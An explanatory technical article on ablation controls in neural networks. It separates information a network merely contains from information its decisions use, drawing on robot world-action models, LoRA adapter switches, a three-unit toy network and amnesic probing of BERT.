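# Ablation controls with a module loaded but disabled: testing whether a representation is used or only present

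## How a network can hold information that it does not use

An ablation study measures what one part of a neural network contributes by disabling that part and comparing how the network behaves with and without it. In one version, the disabled part's weights stay in memory, but its output cannot reach whatever makes the decision. This design has no settled name, and "loaded-but-disabled control" is just a description. Researchers use it to distinguish the information a network contains from the information its decisions depend on. Even a network of three units can contain information that its decisions do not depend on.

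### The parts of the system

A robot arm that clears a table might use a neural network to turn camera images and typed instructions, such as "put the cup in the sink", into movements. Training sets the network's weights, which are the adjustable numbers in its calculation, and they stay fixed afterwards. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the calculation produces for a particular input, so they change with every camera frame. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019) describes the weights as a representation of past data and the activations as a representation of new data.

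Suppose the robot's network also includes a video predictor, which generates the next moments of camera footage. The predictor is a module, meaning a separable part with its own weights whose output other parts can read. While it runs, some pattern in its activations tracks where the cup will be a second from now. A pattern that carries information about something is called a representation. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot policy, a system that maps observations to actions, with roughly this structure. It has 6 billion weights, of which 1 billion belong to a module that produces the movements and most of the rest to a video model.

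Modules in such a system exchange information through attention. Like most language models, this policy is a transformer, which works on tokens. A token can represent a word, a patch of an image or one step of a movement. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update a movement token, the network compares that token's query with the keys of the other tokens, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. If movement tokens attend to tokens of the predicted video, the prediction can inform the movement. *Sparse-WAM* (2026) describes this as the usual arrangement.

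An attention mask is a table of which tokens may attend to which. Where the mask forbids a connection, the share of attention is exactly zero. Yuan and colleagues block movement tokens from attending to future video. They also block the tokens of the current camera image from attending to anything else. Otherwise, these tokens could absorb information about the future and pass it to the movement tokens. A zero share guarantees that no information passes directly through a connection, but a large share doesn't prove that the network uses the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, cites evidence that attention correlates only weakly with causal importance.

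A probe is a small separate model that a researcher trains to read a property out of a network's activations. To look for the cup's future position, a researcher would record activations over many frames, pair each recording with the true position, fit a simple formula (usually a linear one) and test it on scenes not used in the fitting. If the formula works on those scenes, the position is decodable. In an ablation, the researcher removes or disables one part of the network, for instance by overwriting its activations with zeros, and measures what changes. A control condition is the case used for comparison, and ideally it differs from the case of interest in only one respect.

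A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that maps camera images and an instruction to movements. A world-action model (WAM) is a robot policy that builds on a model that predicts future video as well as actions. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026) point out in *From World Models to World Action Models* that a VLA's output contains no prediction of what the camera will see next. Researchers score both kinds in simulation by success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes its task. Yuan and colleagues ran 2,000 trials across 40 tasks on the LIBERO benchmark. On RoboTwin 2.0, which has more than 50 tasks for two-armed robots, they ran 100 trials per task in both tidy and randomised scenes. With 2,000 independent trials and a true success rate of 90%, the standard error is about 0.7 of a percentage point, so a gap of half a point between two policies is weak evidence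 that one is better.

### What "present" and "used" mean

Information is present in a network's activations if someone can recover it from them. That is too loose as it stands, because what one can recover depends on how hard one tries. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) offers a tighter version. Choose a class V of permitted readouts, such as all linear formulas, and a tolerance ε. Write a for the activations, z for the true value of the property and d for the distance between two values. The property is present, relative to those choices, if the best readout γ in V satisfies

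E[ d(γ(a), z) ] ≤ ε,

where E is the average over the situations that the network meets.

The paper applies linear probes to MolmoBot, a VLA. From the part of the network that receives only images and text, the probes recovered the gripper's position with an R² of 0.92 and the target object's position with an R² of 0.75. (R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the probe accounts for; 1 is perfect.) Another linear readout detected whether the robot was touching the object with 91.3% accuracy. Whether an R² of 0.75 is enough to call the target's position "present" depends on the tolerance chosen. The average error was smaller than the gripper's width, which is accurate enough for approaching the object but perhaps not for a delicate grasp.

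A failed probe rules out only one kind of readout, or merely one attempt at training it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) used probes to try to read a language model's answer from its activity before the model had written it. Some of the probes did not train reliably, and the paper does not conclude from this that the information was missing.

"Used" needs a different kind of definition. Information at a given place in a network is used, on a given input, if replacing it there with a value that the network produces on some other input would change the decision. No amount of reading can establish this, since a probe leaves the network exactly as it was. One has to overwrite the activations at that place, let the rest of the calculation run, and compare. Barez and colleagues write the effect as

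s(S, x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S overwritten)),

where x is the input, S the place, f the network and M whatever one measures about the output. M could be the angle of a joint or the success of a whole attempt, and the choice matters: a robot that takes a different path to the sink has changed its decisions even if the cup still arrives.

Under this definition, a representation counts as used whichever way the output moves. In MolmoBot, the researchers edited the representation of the wrist's angle in the middle of a task, and the next commanded movement turned the wrist the opposite way, by about a third of a degree for each degree of the edit. The policy behaved as if it were correcting a wrist that had drifted, so the representation was used as an estimate of the wrist's position rather than as a command. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues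 (2026) distinguish causal relevance, the fact that a part has an effect, from causal role, which is what the part does. An ablation by itself usually shows only causal relevance.

### A network with three units

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, constructed a tiny network in which presence without use is a matter of arithmetic. Its input is three digits (i, j, k). One hidden unit computes i + j, another computes the total i + j + k, and the remaining one copies k. The output weights are (0, 1, 0), so

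output = 0 × (i + j) + 1 × (i + j + k) + 0 × k.

For the input (2, 3, 4), the hidden units take the values 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. The i + j unit holds 5 for this input, 8 for (7, 1, 5), and the correct sum for each of the 1,000 possible inputs. A probe on this unit only has to copy its value to recover i + j with zero error, so i + j is present there by any version of the definition above.

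Then intervene on the same unit, keeping (2, 3, 4) as the input:

| Condition | i + j unit | Total unit | k unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| i + j unit set to zero | 0 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| i + j unit set to its value for (7, 1, 5) | 8 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Total unit set to zero | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Nothing one writes into the i + j unit can move the output, because the network multiplies whatever it finds there by zero.

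A probe cannot recover i + j exactly from the total unit, because when the total is 9, i + j could be 5 or 2. If the digits are independent and equally likely, the best possible estimate of i + j is two-thirds of the total, which gives an R² of 0.67. A researcher who ranked the units by how well a probe reads i + j from them would therefore put a unit with no effect first, ahead of the total unit, which is the only one that drives the output.

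The network adds all three digits in one step. The probe results, however, also fit a reasonable account in which it adds 2 and 3 and then adds 4, as most people would. A probe finds the intermediate sum in one unit and the remaining digit in another, as one would expect if the network worked that way.

The example also shows why the definition of "used" has to specify which copy of the information is meant, by its location in the network. Changing the input from (2, 3, 4) to (6, 3, 4) raises the output from 9 to 13. The output therefore depends on the value of i + j in the input, but not on the copy of i + j in that particular unit.

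The network with dead units is a constructed example, so it shows that a network can hold information it does not use but leaves open how often this happens. Trained networks have ordinary reasons to carry unused information. Barez and colleagues mention leftovers from earlier processing that no later step reads. When Geiger and colleagues examined a trained language model, their probes found the information they were looking for nearly everywhere, while their interventions identified only a few places where the model used it.

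Making the probe simpler doesn't help either. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, reports a belief that linear probes reveal features the network uses, while more complex probes may infer features it doesn't use. But the probe on the i + j unit is already as simple as a probe can be. A common safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract that score from its score on the real labels, which guards against a probe flexible enough to learn anything. The i + j unit would easily pass this check, because the check tests only the probe, and the problem is in the connection after the unit.

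Information can even reach the final scores a network uses to choose its answer without affecting that choice. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives the example of a network that scores two answers, 0 and 1, and picks the one with the higher score. The correct label Z is either 0 or 1, an internal value holds Z exactly, and the two scores are 0 and Z − 2. The scores are thus (0, −2) when Z is 0 and (0, −1) when Z is 1. The second score is enough to identify the label with certainty, but the network always answers 0 because the first score is always higher.

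Overwriting the internal value here changes the scores but not the answer, unless the new value is something like 3, which makes the scores (0, 1) and flips the answer. The network never produces a 3 by itself. This is the reason to restrict replacements to values that occur on other inputs. With arbitrary values, a researcher can make a representation change the answer even if it never does so in normal operation.

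### In the weights, in the activity, in the decision

Saying that the robot "knows" a pushed cup will slide could mean any of three things. The weights of the video predictor may encode how cups slide. The predictor's activations on this frame may contain a prediction of where this cup will end up. Or the arm may move differently because of that prediction. People regularly cite evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

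Language models show how far information in the weights can be from information in an answer. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original text leading up to it, and as known if the model could also answer four questions about it, in different wordings and in both directions. A model may be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig, for example, and fail when asked which band played its first gig at that club. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without first generating intermediate reasoning. With such reasoning, models recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not give directly. The weights were identical in both conditions. (The test infers what the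 weights contain from behaviour, so a fact that no prompt in the test could draw out would count as missing.)

Information can also be present in a network's activity without affecting its decisions. *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, a 2026 study of vision-language-action models (VLAs), found that task information was linearly decodable in every architecture it tested. But it found no significant change in where the policy π0.5 moved its arm when the instruction named a different object in the same scene.

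Information can affect a network's decision on an input only if it is present in the activity on that input, whether or not a probe has found it. It need not be stored in the weights. For example, a cup's current position comes from a robot's camera and could not have been stored during training. Information can also be present in both the weights and the activity without being used. Suppose the robot runs a well-trained video predictor on every frame and accurately forecasts where the cup will slide, but a mask keeps the forecast from reaching the arm. The knowledge is in the weights and the forecast is in the activity, but the arm moves exactly as it would have with any other forecast.

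## What the loaded-but-disabled control holds fixed

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a robot arm uses its video predictor's forecasts. If the researcher compared the robot with a smaller policy that never had a predictor, the two would also differ in size, training, speed and inputs, and any of these differences could explain why one gets more cups into the sink. A loaded-but-disabled control reduces these differences by keeping the predictor's weights in the system. What else stays equal depends on how the researcher disables the module, and on whether the two conditions share one trained network or come from separate training runs.

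### Three ways to disable a module

Every condition uses the same trained network, and therefore the same weights. The simplest way to disable the network's video predictor is to skip its computation and leave its weights loaded in memory.

The robot then acts sooner, which can matter as much as the missing forecast. If a forecast takes 0.3 seconds and a pushed cup slides at 10 centimetres per second, the cup travels 3 centimetres while the full system is still computing. A robot that skips the forecast has less information about where the cup will be, but it also needs that information less. (In a simulator that waits for each command, the delay makes no difference.)

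Skipping a module can also change the random numbers that other modules receive. Many video predictors start from random noise, and so do many policies when they generate a movement. If both draw from one generator and the predictor is skipped, the policy gets different noise even with the same seed, and the arm's movement changes for a reason unrelated to the forecast. Giving each module its own generator prevents this.

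Alternatively, the predictor runs as usual, but a mask blocks every connection through which the arm could read it. Computing time, delay and random numbers now match the full system. Timing both conditions is still worthwhile, because some software skips calculations whose results are never used.

The remaining option is to leave the module connected but replace its output with a neutral value, such as zeros or the average output over many frames. The arm still receives input of the usual shape.

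| Equal to the full system? | Module not run | Module runs, nothing reads it | Output replaced by a neutral value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and parameter count | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Initialisation and training seed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random numbers at test time | Only if the module draws none or has its own generator | Yes | Yes, if the module still runs |
| Computing time and delay | No, both fall | Yes, unless the software drops unread work | Yes, if the module still runs |
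| Shape of what the arm reads | No | No | Yes |

Whether a neutral value has the same effect as removing the module depends on how the network combines its parts. *Modular Neural Computer* (Leon, 2026) describes a network in which zero is neutral. The network runs algorithms, such as finding the smallest number in a list, using modules that Leon designed by hand rather than trained. At each step, every module receives the same inputs and a gate value, and a module whose gate is 0 outputs exactly 0. The network then adds up the outputs. If the smallest number so far is 5 and the next item, in position 4, is 3, the active module outputs (3, 5), meaning the new minimum and the next position. The two inactive modules output (0, 0), so removing them would not change the sum.

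An all-zero token still affects the output of attention. Suppose a movement token attends to two tokens with match scores of 0, so each gets half of the attention. A third, all-zero token also scores 0, so it gets a third of the attention and shrinks the weighted average by a third. A replacement value that never occurred in training can also harm the network's performance by itself.

### Deleted, disabled and enabled

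In a deterministic network, skipping a module and running it unread both give exactly the output that the same network would give with the module's weights deleted. In all three cases, the rest of the calculation receives the same numbers and applies the same weights. ("Deleted" here means deleted from the trained network. A network that someone trains without the module will have different weights elsewhere.)

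Comparing "loaded but disabled" with "enabled" tests whether the robot uses its forecasts. Comparing "loaded but disabled" with "deleted" checks only the apparatus, because we know in advance that those two conditions should not differ.

A researcher can check the apparatus by feeding a few hundred recorded frames to both versions and comparing the commanded joint angles number by number. This does not require thousands of attempts at the task, because a single discrepancy larger than rounding error shows that something is wrong.

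Language-model software already has a switch of this kind for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a pretrained model. Hugging Face's documentation page *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* lists one command that disables all adapters, so the base model runs alone, and another that deletes an adapter to free memory. When a user activates one adapter, any others are "disabled but remain in memory".

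Hugging Face's *LoRA* explains how a popular type of adapter works. Where the base model would multiply an input x by a large matrix of weights W, the adapted model computes

output = Wx + s · B(Ax),

where A and B are two much smaller matrices and s is a fixed scaling factor. Training adjusts A and B while W stays frozen. Disabling the adapter drops the second term and leaves Wx, which is what the base model computed before anyone attached an adapter.

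Some training methods rely on this equality. Direct preference optimisation, for example, trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers while measuring how far it has moved from a reference model. PyTorch's *disable_adapter* describes a switch that sets a "disabled" flag on each adapter and resets it afterwards, so one loaded model can serve as both. It is the model in training when the adapters are on and the reference model when they are off.

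The equality can fail in several ways, and most of them have counterparts in robots:

- Training may have changed weights outside the module. Some adapter settings also train the base model's biases, which are constants added at each layer. The documentation of MindNLP, which offers a version of the same adapter software, warns that with these settings, disabling the adapter does not restore the base model's output.
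- Attaching the module may have changed the base weights. One variant, called LoRA-GA, subtracts part of each base matrix at the start and puts it in the adapter. In a one-number version, a weight of 10 becomes a base weight of 7 and an adapter of 3. With the adapter off, the model runs on 7, even if training has not yet changed anything.
- Old output may survive in storage. Language models keep the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache to avoid recomputing them. If the adapter was on when the model filled the cache, its influence remains after the switch goes off. A robot policy that stores keys and values from earlier frames could leak a forecast in the same way.
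- The switch may have reached only some layers. Hugging Face's *Models* describes a status report that gives "irregular" instead of a plain yes or no when some adapter layers are on and others are off.

Two runs can also differ without any leak. Hugging Face's *Troubleshooting* mentions random sampling without a fixed seed as one cause. Another is dropout, which switches off random units during training and which users sometimes forget to turn off afterwards. Running the same condition twice shows how much of a discrepancy comes from sources like these.

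Even if "disabled" matches "deleted" perfectly, the "enabled" condition may not work, so the setup needs a second check that enabling the module changes the numbers the next part of the network receives. By default, matrix B starts as all zeros, so a new adapter adds nothing to the output until someone trains it. According to the troubleshooting page, a common mistake is to load a trained model with the command meant for creating a new adapter. Anyone who did this would find no difference between "enabled" and "disabled" and might conclude that the model does not use what the adapter learned.

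### Shaping and reading effects

Suppose a robot with a predictor succeeds more often than a robot without one. The predictor could have helped in two ways. The arm may use the predictor's forecasts during the task, or learning to predict video may have improved parts of the network that the arm relies on anyway, such as the layers that process the camera image.

Write T = 1 if the network trained with the module and T = 0 if it trained without it. Write R = 1 if the decision reads the module's output at test time and R = 0 if it doesn't. With Y(T, R) as the average success rate,

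shaping effect = Y(T=1, R=0) − Y(T=0, R=0)

reading effect = Y(T=1, R=1) − Y(T=1, R=0).

Here is an invented example:

| Condition | T | R | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the predictor | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Trained with the predictor, not reading it | 1 | 0 | 72% |
| Trained with the predictor, reading it | 1 | 1 | 80% |

The shaping effect is 72 − 60 = 12 percentage points and the reading effect is 80 − 72 = 8, which together make up the full difference of 20 points. A researcher who ran only the first and last conditions might credit all 20 points to the robot's looking ahead, even though 12 of them remain when the robot never sees a forecast. Researchers can get real numbers for this calculation from robot policies that train on video prediction and then act without it.

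In the fourth combination, T = 0 and R = 1, the arm would read a module it was not trained with. It would not have learned to interpret the module's output, so we could conclude little from a low score. The reading effect is therefore defined only for networks trained with the module.

For a standard LoRA adapter, the shaping effect is zero by design. The base weights are frozen, so the model with its adapter off is the original model, and any improvement must come from the second term in the formula. When a video predictor and an arm train together and share layers, the shaping effect can be large or even negative.

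The shaping effect is also harder to measure than the reading effect. With 100 attempts per condition, the standard error of the difference between 72% and 80% is about 6 points, so an 8-point reading effect would be weak evidence. With 2,000 attempts per condition, the standard error is about 1.3 points. More attempts are not enough for the shaping effect, because it always compares networks from separate training runs, and some runs turn out badly. Averaging out the variation between runs requires several runs with different seeds.

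### Two versions of "trained but unread"

The middle condition in the table is ambiguous because a network can train with the module but not read it at test time for two different reasons.

In one version, a mask keeps the predictor's forecasts from the arm throughout, including during training. The predictor still learns to forecast video, and its training changes the shared layers, but the arm learns to act without the forecasts. This version tests whether training on video prediction helps a robot that will act without predictions.

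In the other version, the arm reads the forecasts throughout training, and the researcher cuts them off afterwards. This fixed-checkpoint ablation measures how much one particular network's behaviour depends on the forecasts at that checkpoint.

The answers can differ enormously. Continuing the invented example, suppose that a robot that learned to lean on its forecasts succeeds only 45% of the time when they disappear:

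| | Never read in training | Read in training, then cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Y(T=1, R=0) | 72% | 45% |
| Shaping effect | +12 points | −15 points |
| Reading effect | +8 points | +35 points |
| Sum | +20 points | +20 points |

The −15 in the right-hand column comes from a robot that had learned to rely on forecasts and lost them without a chance to adjust, so it doesn't show that training with the predictor harmed the robot. A robot that trained without reading forecasts did almost as well as the full system, so the reading effect of 35 points doesn't mean that forecasts are worth 35 points to a robot designer.

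The better version depends on the purpose. Cutting off the forecasts after training holds every weight fixed, so it more closely tests whether this network uses them. But the network may fail because it has never had to act without a forecast, regardless of what the forecasts contained. Blocking the forecasts from the start gives the network time to adapt, but the two networks then have different weights, so the "reading effect" includes anything else the arm with forecasts learned differently. If a paper doesn't report when the module was disabled, readers can't tell which test it used.

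### Two controllers with parts removed

In *Insect-inspired distributed reinforcement learning for active flow control*, Natarajan and Staples (2026) trained a network to run a simulated cooling system with a pump, a heater and three valves. Four small controllers in the network each propose an action, and an arbitration module decides how much weight each proposal gets. The network also has a memory and a "ring state", a recurrent module modelled on the circuit that tracks a fly's heading. To find out which parts mattered, they trained variants from scratch, with ten seeds each.

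In three variants, the weights of the disabled part stay registered in the network but receive no input and no gradient, the signal that adjusts weights during training. The researchers kept the arbitration weights registered to preserve the initialisation and the nominal parameter count. Software usually draws a network's starting weights from one random sequence, so leaving a module out can give later modules different starting weights even with the same seed.

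The three variants happen to cover different ways of disabling a part. The memory does not run at all, zeros replace the ring state, and a constant weight of one quarter for each controller replaces the arbitration:

| Removed part | Accumulated temperature error | Return, first half of training | Return, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | +5% | −6 | −39 |
| Ring state | +3% | −1 | −20 |
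| Arbitration | +0.5% | −59 | −8 |

(The return is the total reward per episode. The full network scored −539 on average in the first half of training and −52 at the end. None of the changes at the end of training was statistically significant.)

These parts were loaded but never learned anything, so the variants belong in the T = 0, R = 0 row. Comparing them with the full network gives the shaping and reading effects only as a sum. For example, a network without arbitration learned more slowly but ended up about as good. But when the researchers forced a dangerous recirculation in the pipes, the full network's arbitration moved almost all of the weight to the controller meant to suppress it. The full network builds its commands from these weights, so it very probably uses them, even though another network can learn to do without them. Disabling arbitration after training would test this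 directly.

Natarajan and Staples acknowledge that these variants have fewer active parameters than the full network. A weight that cannot influence the output adds nothing to what a network can learn, so counting it does not rule out that the full network did better only because it had more capacity. Ruling that out requires a control in which the extra weights serve some other function.

Li, Kuhlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Communication in modular robotic motor control*, did this with a network that controls two simulated arms with twelve muscles. The network has two recurrent modules of 64 units each. At every step, each module receives a message from the other through a learned 64-by-64 matrix. The two matrices contain 8,192 weights in total. One variant removes them. Another, SelfProj, keeps them but feeds each module its own previous state instead of the other module's, which stops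 communication without changing the parameter count. They trained every variant from scratch across 16 settings of noise and energy cost, with ten seeds each. Success required accurate reaching and steady holding.

| Variant | Parameters | Success rate | Distance from target after a reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages delayed by 50–200 ms | 78,092 | 88.8% | 8.5 mm |
| Messages without delay | 78,092 | 77.5% | 9.1 mm |
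| Matrices removed | 69,900 | 87.6% | 11.7 mm |
| SelfProj | 78,092 | 78.1% | 8.9 mm |

Two ways of stopping the same communication gave nearly opposite results. Compared with delayed messages, removing the matrices lowered success by only 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant, but made reaching clearly less accurate. SelfProj lowered success by 10.7 points, with no significant loss of accuracy at the end of a reach.

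This is probably because SelfProj does more than stop communication. It also gives each module an additional path for its own state, and that state is one step old rather than 50–200 milliseconds old. SelfProj's success rate is within a point of the rate for the network whose messages have no delay. This suggests that most of the 10.7 points come from the timing or the additional path rather than from the loss of communication, although the paper does not directly test that pair. Li and colleagues conclude, more cautiously, that matching the parameter count does not reproduce the benefit of delayed communication.

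A strict loaded-but-disabled version would keep the matrices and multiply their output by zero. It would nominally have 78,092 parameters, but given the same starting weights elsewhere and the same random numbers, it would behave exactly like the variant with 69,900.

In the same study, the researchers set one module's messages and muscle commands to zero after training, left all weights unchanged, and measured which arm was impaired more. The opposite arm was impaired slightly more on average. This pattern was stronger in networks with communication, but the difference was not significant. Because the test silences both outputs together, it measures the effect of losing the whole module and cannot isolate the effect of losing the messages.

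### From "behaviour changed" to "the representation is used"

Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of attempts when its arm reads the video predictor and in 72% when it doesn't. Concluding that the arm uses the predicted position of the cup requires five premises, each open to a different objection.

1. The difference is not due to chance. A sceptic can point to too few attempts or, if the conditions come from separate training runs, too few seeds.
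2. The switch stopped the module's output from reaching the decision and changed nothing else. Changes in delay, shifted random numbers and leftover values in a cache all violate this premise. The comparison with a deleted module catches some of these faults, but not a change in delay, which can alter what the robot achieves without altering its command on any recorded frame.
3. The rest of the network works normally without the output. The objection is that zeros or missing tokens put the network in a state it never met in training, so that any disturbance of that size would have made the robot clumsier.
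4. The difference comes from reading the module at test time rather than from training with it. This premise holds automatically when both conditions use the same trained weights. It fails when a researcher compares the full system with a network that trained without the module, since the difference then includes the shaping effect.
5. The part of the output that mattered was the predicted position of the cup. The predictor's output also contains information about the present scene, and the arm may depend on that instead. Or the arm may benefit from the extra computation whatever the forecast shows.

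If all five premises hold, the conclusion follows for this network, in these scenes and on this measure of success. Disabling a module gives the least support to the third and fifth premises. The definition of "used" involves swapping in a value from another input, but disabling the module replaces its whole output with nothing or a constant. A closer test would leave the predictor connected and give the arm a forecast from another scene, in which the cup slides left instead of right. If the arm then reaches left, it is hard to attribute the change to a missing input or a lack of computation.

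The opposite inference, that a representation is not used because behaviour did not change, requires that the measure be sensitive enough to register a change and that no other part of the network fill in for the missing one. The cooling controller shows how easily the second condition can fail. Removing any single part raised the accumulated temperature error by at most 19%. When Natarajan and Staples removed the memory, the ring state, the arbitration and the shared processing together, leaving only four simple controllers, the error rose by 86%. They suggest that the parts partly compensate for one another.

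## Removing a representation from a trained model

A video predictor has its own weights and a definite place where its output enters the rest of the network, so a researcher knows where to disconnect it. Most of what a network represents is not separated this way. The layers that process a camera image may track the cup's position, its colour and its distance from the sink in the same few hundred numbers, and zeroing any one of those numbers could disturb all three. Interpretability researchers instead remove a single direction from the activity, leaving the weights and the rest of the activity unchanged.

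### Subtracting a direction

The activity at one place in a network is a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow x in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so its reading depends only on how far x extends in the direction of those weights. If r is an arrow of length 1 in that direction, the extent is the dot product x·r, and the formula

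x′ = x − (x·r)r

removes it. This is directional ablation.

If r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), then x·r = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and x′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). Another camera frame might give x = (3.8, 3.4). Then x·r = 5, and x′ = (3.8, 3.4) − (3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6) again. The two frames differed only along r, so after the subtraction every later layer receives the same input for both. A probe along (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to r, gives 1 for both frames before and after the subtraction.

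As in a fixed-checkpoint ablation of a module, both conditions use the same trained weights, so any difference is a reading effect. The shaping effect has no counterpart here, because nobody has trained a version of the network without the representation. The bigger difference from module ablation is that one can be less sure the removal is complete. Switching off a video predictor stops all of its output, but to remove a representation one must first find its direction, and the network may also encode the same information along other directions or restore it in a later layer.

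Any change to a network's activity might make the network perform worse, whatever the change removes. The usual check is to see whether removing random directions does as much damage. This check can be too lenient because it matches the number of directions removed but not necessarily the amount of activity. In a space of d dimensions, a random direction accounts on average for 1/d of the squared length of the activity vector x, which is 0.13% when d is 768. A direction found by a probe may account for much more.

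### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used this subtraction to test whether a network uses the information a probe can extract from it. They studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context and represents each word with 768 numbers. They chose six grammatical properties, such as a word's part of speech or whether it begins a phrase.

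For each property, the researchers trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until a new probe was at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. One round is rarely enough, because a second probe can often recover the same information from other directions. Each round removes as many directions as the property has labels. Erasing information about where phrases begin, a property with two labels, required removing 36 directions. Erasing the 41 types of grammatical dependency (subject, object and so on) required removing 738, nearly the whole space. The researchers then passed the remaining activity to the layer that predicts words and counted correct predictions.

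The experiment included two controls. One removes the same number of directions, chosen at random. The other restores the property by appending the correct label to the stripped activations as extra numbers, then retraining the layers that follow. If accuracy recovers, losing that property is enough to explain the drop in accuracy.

BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly before any removal. (The words were visible in the input, which makes the task easy.)

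| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions removed | Words correct, random removal | Words correct, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency type | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
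| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Phrase boundaries, in the last two rows, are the clearest case of information that is present but unused. A probe detects them far more often than chance, but removing them does not harm BERT's predictions. The strongest evidence of use is for coarse part of speech, since removing it lowers accuracy by 32 points, while random removal lowers it by 4.

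The dependency row shows why the random control matters. Removing dependency information lowers accuracy by 87 points, the largest drop, but removing 738 random directions lowers it by 82. Giving the labels back restored accuracy only to 74%, so the procedure had also removed other information. Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency information is important for predicting words, but the only support for this in the accuracy figures is the difference of about 5 points between the two drops.

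Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal (p = 0.87). People often cite this result, but with only six properties, a rank correlation had to reach about 0.9 to be significant, so the test could not have ruled out a moderate relationship. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that probe accuracy does not reliably predict the damage from removal.

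These results are for the last layer before the prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries earlier and no longer need them by then. The results also depend on the input. When the word was hidden, BERT had to guess it from context and got 58% right. Removing information about where phrases end then lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. This effect is small, but in the opposite direction from the earlier one.

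### Readable but inert, and the reverse

Amnesic probing starts with a probe, on the assumption that a network cannot use information that a probe cannot find. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a network in which this assumption would have led researchers to skip the part that mattered.

Huang and Chang trained a vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles in simple images, which it learned to do perfectly for counts from 1 to 10. The transformer has one token per image patch, plus a summary token that collects information for the answer. They copied activity from the model's run on one image into its run on another, a form of content substitution rather than removal.

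One image contained objects A and B, and the other contained only A, which looked identical in both. In the middle layers, copying A's token from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, and copying it the other way changed the answer from 2 to 1. Probes on object tokens at this depth recovered the count poorly. In the final layers, probes on object tokens were over 90% accurate, but copying those tokens did not change the answer.

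Huang and Chang's preliminary explanation is that attention carries information from the object tokens to the summary token in the middle layers but has stopped doing so by the final layers. An object token can then still hold the right count, just as the i + j unit held the right sum, even though no later computation uses it. By contrast, replacing the summary token changed the answer only near the end, although probes decoded the count from it with over 90% accuracy from the middle layers on. Presumably, attention kept overwriting the earlier replacements.

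The poorly decodable tokens must still have contained some information about the count, because copying them changed the network's answer. Decoding the count with the probe was harder because it required identifying the exact number out of ten possibilities, after training on only 750 images, while copying a token only needed to change the answer from 1 to 2. When the rectangle's token was copied from an image with three objects into one with only the rectangle, the answer rose from 1 to 2 but never to 3, so the token seems to have carried a rough signal that there were more objects elsewhere. The evidence comes from one trained network and 20 pairs of images.

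In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) combined probing with removal in a 27-million-weight network that solves puzzles without writing out its reasoning. The network repeatedly revises two internal states, one fast and one slow, and takes its answer from the slow one. Linear probes recovered the digit in a Sudoku cell from the slow state with 98.9% accuracy, and whether that digit clashed with another in its row with 88.3% accuracy. Rodrigues and Kang then used the projection formula to remove the probes' directions in Sudoku and in 30-by-30 mazes. Performance barely changed, and removing the same number of random directions changed it about as much.

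This is easy to overinterpret, because the procedure subtracts only the probe's own direction. Unlike amnesic probing, it does not then search for other directions, so the same information may remain readable elsewhere. This is quite likely in the mazes. Probes for whether a cell was a dead end were 83.5% accurate, but retraining them with different random seeds produced directions almost at right angles to one another, so removing one leaves the others in place.

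Some of the probes had also learned less than their scores suggest. A probe of the slow state predicted with 95.7% accuracy whether the network had drawn a valid path through a maze. By that stage about 93% of the paths were valid, so always predicting "valid" would have been nearly as accurate. Rodrigues and Kang establish that the directions their probes found have no special importance, but not that the network ignores information about clashing digits, which would be surprising for a Sudoku solver.

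Removing a whole state had a much larger effect, which showed up mainly in the share of mazes with a valid path. When the researchers set the slow state to zero at every step, that share fell by 32.5 percentage points, from 93.5% to 61%, while the share of maze cells that the network labelled correctly fell by only 0.8 points. Accuracy per cell alone would suggest that the network hardly needed this state, because the network only needs to copy most of a maze's 900 cells from the input, but a single gap is enough to break a path.

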